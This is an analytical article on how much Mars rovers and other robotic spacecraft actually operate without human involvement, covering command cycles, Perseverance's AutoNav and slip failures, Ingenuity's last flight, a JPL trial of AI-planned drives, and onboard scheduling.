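# Robotic spacecraft and rovers without human support: what their record says about the limits of autonomy

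## How distant robots are controlled and what autonomy means

Robotic spacecraft explore the Moon, the planets and deep space with no crew on board. Rovers are robotic spacecraft that drive across the ground. Nobody can travel out to free a stuck wheel, and a radio signal from Mars or beyond takes minutes or hours, so these machines do much of their work while no person is in control. Their results are mixed. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, drove 411.7 metres in one day in June 2025, farther than any rover before it. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that during the same campaign on the rim of Jezero crater, the rover failed to reach a patch of bedrock that the scientists wanted to study because its wheels slipped by more than 94% on a sandy slope. Other missions have crashed or lost contact with Earth.

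People still do a great deal of the work in robotic missions on Mars, and any conclusion from the record about how much they can leave to a machine has to begin with that work. The same question applies to weapons that select and engage targets without further human action.

### Why nobody drives a Mars rover with a joystick

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres per second. The time a signal takes to travel one way is called the light time. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, which gives a light time of about 12.5 minutes. If a driver in California steered the Perseverance rover with a joystick, a picture of a rock ahead would take 12.5 minutes to reach her, and her correction would take another 12.5 minutes to get back. Perseverance averaged about 93 metres an hour when steering itself up to December 2025, according to Maimone and colleagues.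 At that speed, it would travel nearly 40 metres in those 25 minutes.

The delay varies with the distance between Earth and Mars. Mars moves between 207 and 249 million kilometres from the Sun, and Earth gets at most 152 million kilometres away from it. When both planets are on the same side of the Sun, the gap can shrink to about 55 million kilometres, which a signal crosses in 3 minutes. When they are on opposite sides, it can grow to about 401 million kilometres, or 22.3 minutes. Published ranges differ slightly, but not by enough to matter for rover operations. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* (McBrayer, Chai and Judd) gives a maximum of about 22 minutes. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) gives 4 to 24 minutes, but a 24-minute delay would need a distance of 432 million kilometres,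 and the planets never get that far apart.

*Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) compares the time people need to receive data, decide and send commands with the time the spacecraft has to react. When the first is longer, the spacecraft has to act by itself. The paper's clearest example is Deep Impact, the probe that NASA steered into the comet Tempel 1. The probe approached at 10 kilometres per second, and the comet was only about 7 kilometres across, with an exact size, shape and orbit that nobody could determine in advance. At that speed, a one-minute delay meant 600 kilometres of travel, so the probe had to do the final steering itself.

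A rover is much easier to control because it can stop. On firm ground, a stopped rover is usually in little danger, so people on Earth can take their time deciding what to do next.

### The daily command cycle

Operators typically get at most one chance per sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 39 minutes) to send commands to a rover, according to Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*. The delay between commands is therefore about a day, roughly sixty times the average round trip of a signal. If light time were the only delay, operators could exchange messages with the rover dozens of times per sol. In this way of operating, which engineers call ground-in-the-loop, the robot waits for people on Earth to study its data and send the next commands.

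*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes the daily planning cycle for Curiosity, Perseverance's predecessor. The rover receives its commands in a morning radio window, then has three to five more windows to send data to orbiters, which relay it to Earth. Some of this data arrives after the next planning shift has started. The last relay pass whose data arrives in time is called the "decisional pass", and planners arrange the whole sol around it. The rover must take the pictures they need to plan the next sol before this pass, and those pictures must fit into the available bandwidth. The rover must not drive away after the pass, because the pictures would no longer show where it is.

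On Earth, one group checks the rover's health and what it did, while another builds the next plan. NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* describes one such day through Lydia Kivrak, a student collaborator who took notes at Perseverance's planning meetings. At the kickoff meeting, the team reviews the previous sol and the decisions still open. For about two hours, scientists then pick and name targets, move pictures to times when the target is fully in sun or fully in shadow, and postpone whatever does not fit to the next day. By the second meeting, the team usually knows whether yesterday's plan worked. It makes small corrections, checks that enough power remains, and puts the most urgent data first in the transmission queue. The team goes over the locked plan at a last meeting. About six hours have passed by the time Kivrak uploads her notes.

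The plan then has to be turned into commands, which run to hundreds or thousands of lines for a complex activity. Engineers simulate the commands and check them against the mission's flight rules before sending them all at once. *COCPIT*, a paper by Deliz, Connell and colleagues on the planning software for Perseverance, lists details such as the camera filters, the resolution of each image, the number of photos in a panorama and the place in memory where the data will go. It also notes that people have to choose new targets and drive paths even when everything on the previous sol went perfectly. When engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs the Mars rovers, let an AI model from Anthropic plot a drive for Perseverance, they still ran the commands through a simulated rover first and examined more than 500,000 variables, R&D World reports.

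On Perseverance's sol 345 on Mars, in February 2022, the sun rose at 05:16 but the new plan didn't arrive until around 11:00, according to SpaceDaily's *A Sol in the Life of a Rover*. The rover spent the hours in between on housekeeping: sending data, managing power and checking instruments. It did the sol's science afterward.

The difference in day length between Mars and Earth makes planning harder still. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so morning on Mars drifts around the clock in California and comes full circle in a little over five weeks. For part of that time the rover's end-of-day data arrive late in the Earth day, and the team cannot finish a plan before the rover's next morning unless it works through the night. Gaines and colleagues call the affected sols "restricted", because the rover may only do things that will not invalidate the data already on Earth. Perseverance's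 team lived on Mars time for only the first 67 sols. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) reports that sols of this kind made up 18%, 39% and 42% of the three science campaigns between June 2021 and September 2023. A Perseverance planning lead also told the Museum of Science that her team plans Monday to Friday, so a plan made before a weekend has to cover several sols.

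A faster process on the ground would eliminate some of this waiting, and so would a rover that needed fewer decisions from its operators. None of the waiting is due to the time signals take to travel at the speed of light.

### Automation and autonomy

In a chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, Chad Frost of NASA's Ames Research Center distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by whether they make their own choices (Frost, 2011). An automated system follows a script, however sophisticated, and when it meets a situation the script does not cover, it stops and waits for people, or "phones home", as Frost puts it. An autonomous system keeps trying to reach its objective on the spot, even when something unexpected happens. This distinction is more useful here than the common use of "autonomous" for almost any machine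 that moves without anyone touching it.

Automation means carrying out choices that people made in advance, and stopping for help when none of them fits. Autonomy means the ability to choose one's own actions toward a goal, including when something unplanned happens. NASA's definition, which Amini and colleagues take from the agency's 2015 technology roadmap, emphasizes achieving goals independently of external control. That is close, but independence alone is a weak test, because a satellite that runs a timer for a month with nobody listening is independent in a way, even though it makes no choices.

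Real machines mix the two. Frost's household example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which works out the shape of a room for itself but cannot clean its own brushes. Perseverance's driving modes give a more exact picture, because the same vehicle can run in any of them:

- In unguarded mode it follows the path that people sent, whatever its cameras show.
- In guarded mode it checks the ground ahead and stops at an obstacle.
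- In the mode that engineers call AutoNav it checks the ground and finds its own way round.

Only AutoNav involves a choice of path, and when the software finds no safe way forward, it ends the drive and waits for instructions from Earth. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, list this as a common, normal and even helpful way for such a drive to end. Most robotic spacecraft and rovers work similarly, making their own choices within set limits and following a fixed rule when they reach one.

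The share of driving counted as autonomous also depends on how autonomy is defined. Verma and colleagues report that 88% of Perseverance's driving up to October 2022 was autonomous. In their breakdown by mode, AutoNav accounts for 75.6% of the driving. The 88% also includes guarded driving and stretches on which the rover mapped the terrain while following a path from Earth.

### Three meanings of "without human support"

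"Without human support" can mean that nobody is on site. This is true of every Mars rover, so no one can wipe a lens or pull a wheel out of sand.

Autonomy can also mean that nobody steers in real time. The rovers are autonomous in this sense too, because signals from Earth take too long to reach them for real-time steering. In April 2022, Perseverance covered 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone on Earth confirming its position before it set off again, though the plan for all three sols had come from Earth.

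The phrase can also mean that nobody is involved at all, but no rover has ever worked that way. The ground team makes most of Curiosity's decisions, according to Cardoso and colleagues. On Perseverance, the robotic operations team, which handles driving, the arm, sampling and the mechanisms, has had up to 60 engineers, according to Maimone and colleagues. They do not all work the same shift, and when the team had about 50 members in late 2022, most also worked part time on other things, such as flight software and testing. But this is only one of five operations teams, and the others look after the ground data systems, the rover's engineering, the instruments and the science. Even when AutoNav is driving, it stays inside limits that people set for each drive, marking off zones with hazards the software cannot recognise, such as soft sand.

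About every 26 months, people lose reliable contact with their robots on Mars because the Sun comes between the two planets and garbles or blocks the radio link. McBrayer and colleagues calculate that Mars will spend an average of about 12 days within two degrees of the Sun in the sky, which they take as the limit for reliable contact, over eight of these conjunctions between 2034 and 2049. Mission teams put their robots into a planned stand-down during conjunction and reduce the data they produce, instead of letting them carry on alone. Perseverance spent 19 sols on this during its first science campaign. The teams may be more cautious than they need to be, but this practice is good evidence of how far they trust the machines without a daily check.

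The closest thing to the third meaning in Frost's survey is Remote Agent, experimental software on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft NASA launched in 1998. Remote Agent took high-level goals, planned and carried out its own schedule, and diagnosed faults using a model of the spacecraft. It ran the spacecraft for 29 hours without human control and dealt with both simulated and real failures. Engineers expected such software to spread quickly, but more than a decade later Frost was writing about why it had not. He also warns that a short period of autonomy may be worse than none, because people who have to step into a process that was supposed to run by itself must first spend a lot of time finding out what state the spacecraft is in and how it got there.

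### What would count as underperforming

Even an obvious failure, such as losing the vehicle, is weak evidence about autonomy until the cause is known, because a worn-out part can end a mission in which the software made no mistake.

Idle time is harder to interpret, because a rover that sits still may be waiting for a plan or may be in safe mode, the minimal state in which a spacecraft stays powered and in contact while people diagnose a problem. In the three Perseverance campaigns that Sun and colleagues analysed, only 50 to 54% of sols moved the campaign forward. The rover was not responsible for all the others. Restricted sols result from the difference between Mars and Earth time and from working hours on Earth, and "fault sols" include days when antennas on Earth failed to transmit the plan.

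Most of the thirteen Curiosity operations staff interviewed by Gaines and colleagues described productivity as the amount of science per sol, or the number of sols it takes to reach an objective. Robots are slow by these measures compared with a person. According to Frost, the rovers Spirit and Opportunity together drove a little over 18 miles (29 kilometres) in their first six years on Mars. That is about 7 metres per rover per day, and a person could walk the whole distance in two days.

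But the person has to be there, and the astronauts who landed on the Moon went home after a few days. Frost quotes Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who said in 1980 that a remotely operated vehicle covering just one kilometre a day could have surveyed a substantial area of the Moon in the decade after the first landing.

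## Driving and flying over unknown ground

No Mars rover has yet driven Minsky's kilometre in a day. Perseverance has come closest, driving 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, almost all of it under AutoNav. Engineers log how far the rovers drive in each mode, so the record shows fairly precisely what ground the software can handle and where people have to take over.

### How AutoNav finds a path

People on Earth plan a drive before the rover starts it. In *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues describe how the rover's drivers worked during a month of long drives in March and April 2022. They drew a route on pictures taken from orbit, split it into straight legs of up to about 120 metres, and marked soft sand and similar hazards as keep-out zones, because AutoNav detects only the shape of the ground. The drivers usually planned the first stretch, up to 30 metres,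 by hand from the latest pictures, then switched on AutoNav.

From there the rover finds its own way to each waypoint. Cameras on its mast take a stereo pair, two pictures of the same ground from slightly different positions. A near rock shifts more between the two pictures than a far one, so the computer can work out the distance to each point. Perseverance measures about 600,000 points each time it assesses the terrain, while Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover, measured about 20, according to Exame's *Robô da Nasa bate recorde de distância percorrida em Marte* (2026). The software turns the points into a height map, a grid in which each cell holds the height of the ground. The rover checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.

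Perseverance runs a newer version of AutoNav called ENav (Enhanced Autonomous Navigation). ENav lays about 1,700 candidate paths over the map and ranks them, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Ranking is quick, but checking that the rover can follow a path without hitting anything or tipping too far takes much more computing, so ENav checks only the few highest-ranked paths.

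This clearance check takes a lot of computation because of the suspension. Perseverance's six wheels sit on jointed arms that rise and fall with the ground, so its belly clearance depends on the height of all the wheels at once. An exact calculation for every position along every path would take too long on a processor that runs at 133 megahertz. ENav instead draws a box on the map around the place where each wheel will stand, finds the highest and lowest ground inside the box, and works out the worst tilt and the smallest clearance that those heights allow. If even the worst case is acceptable, the path is safe. IFLScience's *NASA Releases Video of Perseverance Rover’s Record-Breaking Drive on Mars* reports that engineers made the boxes larger because a slipping wheel may end up somewhere other than planned. The check also rejects some paths that the rover could have driven safely, and among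 dense rocks it may reject all of them.

ENav picks the best path that passes and steers along it while the cameras collect the next pictures. A second process checks how far the rover has moved. Counting wheel turns is unreliable on Mars because a wheel can spin in sand without moving the rover forward. Visual odometry instead compares pictures taken about a metre apart, finds the same pebbles and edges in both, and calculates the rover's movement from how they have shifted. The shortfall from the commanded movement is called slip. If the wheels turn enough to cover one metre but the rover moves only 40 centimetres, the slip is 60%.

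Most drives end because time runs out. JPL's engineers log even this as a fault, along with most cases in which AutoNav finds no safe path, so a raw count of "mobility faults" overstates how often the rover has trouble. Faults that do indicate trouble include too much slip, too many failures of visual odometry, and a motor drawing too much current. Of the 24 drives in the 2022 campaign, 22 ran until their time was up. One stopped because AutoNav found no safe path, and a software bug reset the computer during the other.

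During that campaign the team could never plan more than about four and a quarter hours of driving on a sol, because the motors have to warm up in the morning, a low Sun shines into the cameras, and the rover generally has to stand still for radio contact. For the record drive in June 2025, the operations team made the driving time as long as it could, according to Maimone and colleagues. The rover set off as soon as its motors were warm, and the team used the tilt of the local ground to work out how late the rover could drive before the Sun entered the picture. The team also timed a mid-drive heading check, which uses the position of the Sun, so that the rover would not have to stop and wait for it. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the driving time as about 4 hours and 24 minutes. AutoNav steered for 403 of the 411.7 metres, but people had a large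 part in how long the rover could keep driving.

### Why earlier rovers used it so little

The older rovers also had AutoNav, but Spirit and Opportunity used it for only about 5% of their distance and Curiosity for about 6%, mainly because it was slow. The rovers had to stop for about two minutes at each step to process the pictures, and they covered ground as much as four to ten times more slowly when driving autonomously. Their drivers therefore used it mostly to add a few tens of metres at the end of a drive that people had planned.

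Perseverance has a second computer with a chip configured for image processing. It analyses images while the rover is moving, so the wheel motors now limit the rover's speed. Up to December 2025, the rover averaged 93 metres an hour under AutoNav and 82 in unguarded mode. These averages do not show that AutoNav is faster on the same ground, because people may take over where the ground is difficult, but using AutoNav no longer slows the rover down.

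| Rover | Landed | Share of distance under AutoNav | Usual pause per step | Most driven in any 31 sols (to April 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | 2004 | about 5% | about 2 minutes | 1,726 m |
| Opportunity | 2004 | about 5% | about 2 minutes | 1,906 m |
| Curiosity | 2012 | about 6% | about 2 minutes | 1,553 m |
| Perseverance | 2021 | about 75% (December 2025) | none | 5,063 m |

The shares in the table come from Exame for Spirit and Opportunity, Robotics Center for Curiosity, and Maimone and colleagues for Perseverance. The pauses and distances come from Rankin and colleagues. They point out that damaged wheels and the priority given to sampling kept Curiosity's drivers from using AutoNav more, so its 6% is a poor measure of what the software could do. China's Zhurong rover, which landed in May 2021, did more than 40% of its driving autonomously over roughly its first kilometre.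 Its longest autonomous stretch in one sol was 15 metres.

AutoNav also helps on ground that people cannot see well from orbit. In mid-2023 Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that planners chose the general route and AutoNav found the way between the boulders. The rover drove 759 metres in all and met hazards that did not show up in satellite pictures. Tyler Del Sesto, who works on the software, estimates in Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* that the crossing took six sols of driving and that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more. The Curiosity figure is a developer's guess, since that rover never drove there, but it fits the measured speeds.

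On 11 October 2026 Perseverance became the vehicle that has driven farthest on another world. An ordinary drive of 91.31 metres brought its total to 45.22 kilometres, according to OKDiario's *Es oficial*, compared with Opportunity's 45.16. Perseverance took about five and a half years to reach its total, and Opportunity almost 15.

Published distances do not always match. Maimone and colleagues put the rover at 42.3 kilometres on 11 December 2025, but JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026) reports that it completed a marathon, 42.195 kilometres, on 14 June 2026. The December figure is commanded distance, which includes wheel motion lost to slip. The public odometer evidently uses another measure, probably one closer to the distance actually covered.

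### What the 90% counts

News reports usually give 90% as the share of Perseverance's driving done autonomously. Maimone and colleagues also write that the share was over 90% by December 2025, but their own table seems inconsistent with that figure. It gives 75.28% for AutoNav, 0.61% for guarded driving and 23.42% for unguarded driving. AutoNav and guarded driving together come to less than 76%.

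The rest of the 90% is in the unguarded row. Verma, Maimone and colleagues, in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, count as the team did for the 88% of October 2022, and include unguarded driving with mapping switched on. Their table, which runs to September 2024, splits the unguarded driving into parts, and the sum works out:

- AutoNav: 75.08%
- guarded: 0.61%
- unguarded, with visual odometry and mapping: 15.31%
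- total: 91.00%

In the third of these modes, the rover photographs the ground and builds a height map, but it would follow the drivers' path even if the map showed a boulder in the way. It probably builds the map so that AutoNav has one ready when it takes over. If autonomy means choosing one's own actions, this mode is automation, and without its 15 percentage points the autonomous share is about three quarters.

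The paper on ENav, as quoted by IFLScience, accurately reports that by 28 October 2024 about 90% of Perseverance's 32.1 kilometres of driving "has used ENav to evaluate the terrain". In The Straits Times' *NASA’s Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*, the rover's project manager, Steven Lee, says 90% of its drives were autonomous, "with no human intervention". This turns a share of distance into a share of drives and leaves out the people who set the waypoints and keep-out zones for all of them. The usual comparison with 5% for Spirit and Opportunity also overstates the difference. Rankin and colleagues count only AutoNav driving when they put the older rovers below 7%, so the comparable figure for Perseverance is 75%.

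That share has barely changed, from 75.6% in October 2022 to 75.08% in September 2024 and 75.28% in December 2025. Subtracting one table from the next shows that AutoNav steered about 9.5 of the 12.6 kilometres driven between the last two dates, or 76%. Much of that driving was on the steep rim of Jezero crater, so the software kept its share on more difficult ground, though it needed a good deal of human help.

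People also raise AutoNav's share of the driving by choosing easier routes. In 2022, the direct route to Perseverance's next destination, an ancient river delta, was 2.4 kilometres long and crossed Séítah, an area of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. The planners sent the rover on a 4.8-kilometre detour because they expected AutoNav to manage 200 to 250 metres a sol on the easier ground and often less than 50 in Séítah. They were right, and Rankin and colleagues report that AutoNav planned 94.8% of the driving in that campaign. It achieved that percentage on a route that experienced people had chosen to suit it.

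### Slopes, buried rocks and loose soil

From 20 March to 24 May 2024, Perseverance could not use AutoNav at all. Planners had run out of easy routes, and people had to guide the rover by hand through rocky, tilted ground. The software's settings kept it from climbing slopes steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had taken that limit from the worst results of a test version of Curiosity in pure sand, and the limit had hardly mattered during Perseverance's three years on the crater floor.

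A group of engineers then reviewed the settings and software to see what they could relax. They used simulations to check that a higher tilt limit would not make AutoNav perform worse overall. Verma (2026) reports in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the limit is now 24 degrees. Other changes took longer. Perseverance began using a new version of its driving software in August 2025, but some of the new features stayed off for months because engineers had removed motors from the test rover on Earth and could not finish testing the features.

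So AutoNav was too cautious for that terrain, and a person looking at the same slope could see a way through. The harder cases are those in which the pictures mislead both the software and people. In late August 2023, after more than 20 kilometres of driving, Perseverance's steering motors registered their first faults. Twice, wheels had pushed against rocks that looked small but were the tips of large, firmly buried ones, which Verma and colleagues compare to icebergs. A height map can't show the buried part of a rock, and the people who studied the pictures hadn't spotted it either.

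Perseverance had similar trouble on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that it climbed on its way up the crater rim from 28 September to 21 October 2024. Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but this is a misprint, since the sol numbers correspond to 2024 and the rover reached the top of the rim that December. The soil was much looser than the planners had expected, and the wheels slipped so badly that drive after drive stopped with a fault, even after the team had raised the limit on permitted slip. The planners had expected a simple drive because the slope was only moderately steep and looked like soil that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before.

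The rover's human planners found the way out of this. They noticed rocks showing through the soil on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the ground there might be less slippery. To reach it, they had the rover drive sideways along the slope, then backwards, then both at once. They also let it swing further off its heading and, for the first time on Mars, used slip tables, settings that let AutoNav keep working with slip limits above 50%. The team took about three weeks to get the rover up.

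Raising a limit is easy, and the software could in principle do it itself, but it is hard to know whether doing so is safe. Slip limits exist because a rover that keeps spinning its wheels can get permanently stuck, as Spirit did. High slip on a firm slope slows the rover, but the same slip in deep sand can end the mission. AutoNav cannot tell firm ground from deep sand by the shape of the surface. The planners could at least make an informed guess from the rocks, the rover's behaviour over the previous metres and years of driving on other slopes.

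### Seventy-five metres of featureless ground

Near the top of the climb, the slip returned to normal. The ground at Lookout Hill was smooth and firm, with no obstacles, but the rover got into trouble because the surface was too bland for visual odometry to find enough features to follow from one picture to the next.

On 25 November 2024 the first of three drives there stopped with a fault. Achenbach's Washington Post report from the planning room, *Mars rover drivers face a steep and slippery slog out of a crater*, describes what the drivers did next. They had to plan three days of driving before Thanksgiving and hoped to cover more than 600 metres. By default the rover tolerated ten failures of visual odometry before it stopped, and the drivers discussed raising this limit to 20. One colleague worried that the rover might be on a steeper hill with more slip than they thought, but he talked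 himself out of it and they went ahead. The rover drove about 50 metres. According to Maimone and colleagues, it stopped after 21 failures, one more than the new limit.

For the third drive, on 3 December, the team switched off the standard protection and wrote its own check, which required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. The planners thought this was safe because the rover's mechanical design allows it to free itself even after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without moving it forward, and because the ground had been firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more texture.

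Over the whole mission up to December 2025, visual odometry had a success rate of 99.83%. That means about one failure in 590 attempts, which hardly sounds like something that could stop a rover twice in four days. The average hides how the failures are distributed, as some arithmetic with the published figures shows:

- The bland stretch was about 75 metres long and accounted for 34 failures, or 42% of the total. The total must therefore be about 81.
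- If 81 failures are 0.17% of all attempts, the rover made roughly 48,000 attempts. Over 42.3 kilometres that is one every 0.9 metres, which agrees with the figure from Rankin and colleagues of about one stereo pair per metre.
- At that spacing, 75 metres take about 85 attempts. With 34 failures, the failure rate on the bland stretch was about 40%.
- Everywhere else, 47 failures in more than 47,000 attempts make a rate of about 0.1%.

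Visual odometry was therefore about 400 times as likely to fail on this stretch as on the rest of the route. The factor is uncertain because the team changed the settings between drives and the spacing of the pictures varies, but no reasonable correction would bring it close to one. The stretch made up less than 0.2% of the distance. Applying the average rate to it would have given an expected 0.14 failures, so a limit of ten would have seemed far more than enough.

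An average like 99.83% mostly reflects the ground where the rover has driven most, and people chose that ground partly because the rover does well on it. The average is a fair guide to the next hundred metres of similar ground, but it is nearly useless on new terrain, because whatever makes one picture unreadable makes the next one unreadable too. For the same reason, doubling the permitted number of failures did not help much. The higher limit would have been ample for occasional failures, but the rover was failing at almost every second or third attempt.

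Summerland Trail and the two months without AutoNav fit this pattern, although nobody has published equally detailed failure rates for them. In all three cases, the system worked well for kilometres and then stopped working across a whole area.

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, had the same weakness, with much worse consequences. Its software navigated by tracking features on the ground in pictures from a downward-pointing camera, and combined their movement with readings from motion sensors and a laser that measured height. Engineers had designed this system for flat ground with plenty of pebbles. By January 2024 the helicopter had made 71 flights instead of the planned five, and had reached an area of smooth sand ripples.

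Ingenuity's 71st flight ended early. On 18 January 2024 the team sent the helicopter straight up on a short flight to work out where it was. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and started down, but Perseverance lost contact with it shortly before it landed. Pictures later showed broken rotor blades. In December 2024, engineers at JPL and AeroVironment, which had helped to build the helicopter, reported that about 20 seconds after take-off the navigation software could no longer find enough features on the ground to follow. Most likely, the helicopter then touched down while still moving sideways, hit the slope of a ripple, and tipped so abruptly that the blades snapped.

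That is the best available reconstruction, since nobody could examine the wreck. Ingenuity never flew again, but its electronics survived, and it kept sending data to Perseverance until 26 November 2024, according to Maimone and colleagues.

Both vehicles lost track of their own movement because the ground had too little texture. Perseverance could stop safely on firm ground, and it waited there over a holiday weekend until its drivers came back to work and could help. The helicopter could not stop in the air, because hovering requires the measurement that had failed, and its flight was over long before a signal could have reached Earth. The rover's software was not obviously better than the helicopter's at reading bland ground, since it failed at about 40% of attempts on the worst stretch.

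### Finding its place on the map

Even when visual odometry works, it measures only the rover's movement from one picture to the next. Each measurement has a small error, and the errors add up. As the rover drives, its position becomes less certain on the orbital map, where people draw waypoints and keep-out zones. To guarantee that the rover stays out of a zone, AutoNav has to keep it farther away as this uncertainty grows.

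That was why AutoNav found no path on one of the 2022 drives. On 20 March the rover was supposed to pass between two small craters, and the drivers had put keep-out zones on both so that it would not drive over a rim. It had driven 470 metres since people last determined its position. Its position was by then so uncertain that AutoNav could not guarantee to miss both zones, so it stopped, even though there was a real gap between them. The drivers had expected this. Until 2026 the only remedy was for people on Earth to match the rover's pictures to the orbital map by hand and send it a corrected position.

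Perseverance can now find its position on a map without human help, using a method JPL calls global localization. The rover takes five stereo pairs of images of its surroundings, converts them into an overhead view and finds the best match on a stored orbital map, which shows details down to about half a metre. The calculation runs on a commercial processor that NASA installed to communicate with Ingenuity. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but some of its memory has become faulty, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree.

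Perseverance completed the full procedure for the first time on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. Its first attempt to work out its position failed because of a memory error, but the next two gave the same result, which the rover adopted as its new position. A second test on 16 February ran without errors. The aim is to let the rover drive a kilometre or more on a single plan. In Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, Mark Maimone says the newest software teaches the rover "to steer less and roll more".

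Global localization does a job that people used to do every few sols. People still have to prepare the map and send it to Mars, as they did in December 2025 for the first test. The system also does not help with loose soil. Because it matches shapes in the rover's pictures to shapes in the map, it may not have worked well on the featureless ground at Lookout Hill, though JPL has not reported a test in such a place.

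### Routes from an AI model

People still chose the waypoints until December 2025, when JPL tried giving the task to Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Claude used the same data as human planners, including pictures from orbit and a model of the slopes. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous route with waypoints.

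The experiment automated a planning task on Earth and did not change the rover's autonomy. Perseverance received a list of waypoints, as it would have from a human planner, and its own software still checked for hazards and compared possible paths along the way.

Before sending the drive commands to Mars, JPL's engineers tested them on their simulated rover, which has more than 500,000 variables, to make sure they were compatible with the flight software. Such a simulation can catch a command that the rover cannot carry out. It may not show engineers that they have misjudged a patch of sand, because a simulated slope is only as slippery as its modelers expect, and on Summerland Trail those expectations were wrong.

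JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but not whether anyone changed a waypoint afterwards or how the route compared with one a person would have drawn. The distances were ordinary, since 15 of the 24 drives in the 2022 campaign were longer than 210 metres. The two uneventful drives show that a language model can produce a usable route on ground that AutoNav handles well, and such models could save planners a lot of work if the results hold up. The drives provide little evidence of how a model would do on the kind of slope where the human planners made mistakes.

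## Planning the day's work on board

Driving fills only a few hours of a sol. Perseverance also has to take pictures, make measurements, warm its motors, send data to orbiters and sleep. Until October 2023, people on Earth decided when each block of this work would start. Since then the rover's On-Board Planner has set the schedule, though people still write the list of tasks.

### Time lost to safety margins

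People on Earth cannot predict exactly how long a rover's task on Mars will take. Imaging time depends on the light and on what is in view, and driving time depends on the ground. The rover must also warm its motors before they can turn safely, and how long that takes depends on temperatures that people can only forecast.

Curiosity's planners group activities into blocks and give each block a fixed time slot, as Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*. The slot includes some margin in case the work runs long. A "cleanup" period follows, in which the rover ends anything still running so that the next block can start on time. Planners' estimates are already cautious, so the work usually ends before it reaches the margin, and the rover sits idle until the next block.

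Waiting uses up energy as well as time. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, a talk on the On-Board Planner's first two years, Chien (2025) points out that Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, even if it is otherwise idle.

An invented schedule shows how rescheduling helps. Suppose a rover has three tasks to finish before a relay pass at 14:00. Planners allot 60, 80 and 60 minutes, but the tasks take only 30, 60 and 50. The scientists would also like a 40-minute panorama. If start times are fixed, the planners leave it out because the panorama and its 20-minute margin would run past 14:00. If the rover can reschedule, they can list it as optional.

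| Illustrative example | Fixed times | Rescheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph an outcrop | 10:00–10:30, then idle to 11:00 | 10:00–10:30 |
| Measure a rock with a spectrometer | 11:00–12:00, then idle to 12:20 | 10:30–11:30 |
| Take close-up pictures | 12:20–13:10, then idle to 13:20 | 11:30–12:20 |
| Take the panorama | not done | 12:20–13:00 |
| Sleep | 13:20–14:00 | 13:00–14:00 |

With fixed times, the rover spends an hour awake and idle. With rescheduling, it takes the panorama and still sleeps 20 minutes longer. The example leaves out heating, which often determines whether a task can be moved. If the spectrometer were not warm until 11:00, finishing the first task at 10:30 would not let it start any earlier, so a useful scheduler has to move the heating too.

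### Where Curiosity's sols went

The 2016 study of Curiosity by Gaines and colleagues measured how productive a rover was under fixed times. Besides interviewing operations staff, they went through three campaigns sol by sol, using the plans, the team's reports and the rover's telemetry. At Pahrump Hills and Marias Pass, the team was exploring an area of interesting rock. Artist's Drive was mainly a journey, 567 metres towards the higher levels of Mount Sharp. The study sorted the 67 sols by what each contributed to its campaign:

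| Type of sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant progress | 8 | 13 | 14 | 35 |
| Unexpected extra drive | 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Too little data after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Campaign work postponed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| No time to plan a full sol | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 24 | 67 |

The last four types add up to 32 low-productivity sols, or 48%. Terrain caused most of the extra drives. For example, two drives at Marias Pass stopped early because the ground had too few features for the rover to track its position. The same thing happened to Perseverance at Lookout Hill nine years later.

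The twelve sols with too little data were in plans that covered several sols. After the rover drove on one sol, scientists could not choose targets for the next because nobody on Earth had seen its new location. Late data like this had restricted 41% of Curiosity's sols up to the time of the study.

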